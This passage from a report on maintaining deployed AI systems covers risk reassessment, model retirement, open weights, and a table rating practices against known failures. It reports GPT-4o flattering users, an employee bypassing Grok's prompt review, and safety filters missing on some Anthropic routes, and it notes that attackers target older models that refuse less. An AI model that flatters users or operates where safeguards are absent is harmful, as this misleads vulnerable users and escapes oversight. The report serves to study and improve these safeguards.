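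SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its August report. Anthropic attributed the change to the incidents in its security tests, although it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. It also corrected its February report, which had overlooked the platforms with the missing filters. Reassessment can therefore correct an earlier mistake, but Anthropic's February assessment failed to identify this gap while it was still open.

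Outside reviewers might have asked about those platforms if they had known about them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examines part of the August report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check its reasoning but not look for what it left out. Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing and METR kept all its conclusions.

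The standard also changes between assessments. Anthropic issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and July 2026. One threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people develop new biological or chemical weapons, but now covers AI that can replace scarce human experts. As with the Model Spec, readers can compare ratings made under different versions only if someone applies both versions to the same model.

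Most of the chatbot failures in the public record lasted between 16 hours and six weeks, so an assessment every three to six months would have come too late. Assessments at that interval are better suited to slow changes and neglected assumptions. Oxford AIGI recommends that evaluators state how long they expect a result to hold and which changes would invalidate it sooner.

### Retiring a model

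When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back for paying users within days because so many people complained. Some had built their work around its habits, and others missed its manner and felt they had lost a companion. When OpenAI finally retired the model in February 2026, it said 0.1% of users still chose it each day. For a service with 200 million daily users, that would be 200,000 people. Some of the users most attached to GPT-4o may also have been the ones its flattery harmed most, so it is hard to know how much weight to give their wish to keep it.

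Researchers also cannot repeat an experiment on a model that nobody offers anymore. A company can reduce this problem by storing the weights. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

Keeping an old model in service takes more work than storing it. A company that runs six models in each of four products has 24 combinations to check whenever it changes a shared safeguard, and it may no longer employ anyone who knows the oldest models well. Attackers can also choose which model to target. If a new version refuses 99% of harmful requests and an older one refuses 90%, they will use the older one, and improving the newer one won't stop them.

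A company can retire a model only where it controls the servers. Many hospitals kept using Epic's first sepsis model long after the second appeared, because each customer decides when to switch.

### Weights that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy them to their own computers. The developer can replace the original download with a better version, but the old copies keep working. The developer can't patch those copies or restore a filter that someone has removed, and it receives no logs that would reveal misuse. A licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer has to find out about a violation before it can act. O'Brien, Ee and Williams therefore advise developers of the most capable models to keep control over access.

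Upkeep then falls to whoever runs the model, and fine-tuning makes it harder. Let $w$ be the published weights and $p$ the change that the developer makes to correct a fault. The developer has tested $w + p$. A hospital that has fine-tuned the model by $d$ could add the same correction, but it would then be running

$$w + d + p$$

which nobody has tested. The correction might work just as well, or it might interfere with what the model learned at the hospital. The safer course is to start from the corrected weights, repeat the fine-tuning and run every test again, which requires the hospital to have kept its training data.

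Published weights have advantages for upkeep too. No company can change or withdraw the copy a hospital relies on, and outsiders can examine the weights as well as the answers. If the developer goes bankrupt, somebody else can take over maintenance. These advantages matter most to organisations with the staff to use them.

### The practices against the failures

The table checks each practice against seven failures. Plain text records what happened, and italics mark inferences about what the practice would probably have done. Preventing a failure counts as catching it.

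| Practice | GPT-4o's flattery | Grok, May 2025 | Grok, July 2025 | Claude Code's lost reasoning | EuroSCORE's overprediction | RTBF's suggestions beside suicide reports | Anthropic's missing filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated tests | Missed | *Would catch* | *Would miss* | Missed | *Would miss* | *Would miss* | *Would miss* |
| Staged release and rollback | Missed | *Would catch* | *Would catch* | *Would miss* | *Would miss* | *Would miss* | *Would miss* |
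| Analysis of real use | Caught | *Would catch* | Caught | *Would catch* | Caught | *Would miss* | Missed |
| User and staff reports | Caught | Caught | *Would catch* | Caught | *Would miss* | Caught | *Would miss* |
| Incident records | *Would miss* | Missed | Missed | Missed | *Would miss* | *Would miss* | *Would miss* |
| Fixed model versions | *Would catch* | *Would miss* | *Would miss* | Missed | Missed | *Would miss* | *Would miss* |
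| Scheduled reassessment | *Would miss* | *Would miss* | *Would miss* | *Would miss* | *Would catch* | *Would miss* | Missed |
| Retirement | *Would miss* | *Would miss* | *Would miss* | *Would miss* | *Would catch* | *Would miss* | *Would miss* |

Several of the inferences are conditional. Staged release would have caught Grok's faults only if xAI had applied it to every edit and to every program that adds text to the prompt. The employee who bypassed the review in May might also have bypassed the stages. Analysis of real use would have caught Claude Code's lost reasoning if Anthropic had measured how much earlier reasoning each request contained, though that check is easy to suggest in hindsight. A fixed end date could have taken EuroSCORE out of use before its predictions became so inaccurate, although retirement does not itself detect faults.

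The table understates the value of repeated tests, because the faults they catch before release seldom become public. It favors user reports, because complaints are often how a failure becomes public, but those reports came after the harm had begun.

None of the practices caught Anthropic's missing filters, and probably none would have. Tests of the public product would have found the filters working, and a contractor who wanted help with a weapon would have had no reason to report that they were missing elsewhere. A more direct check would be to take a harmless request that the filters are known to block, send it through every route to the model, including internal ones, and confirm that the filters stop it and the log records it. Engineers could automate this check and run it daily, but they would first need a complete list of the routes.
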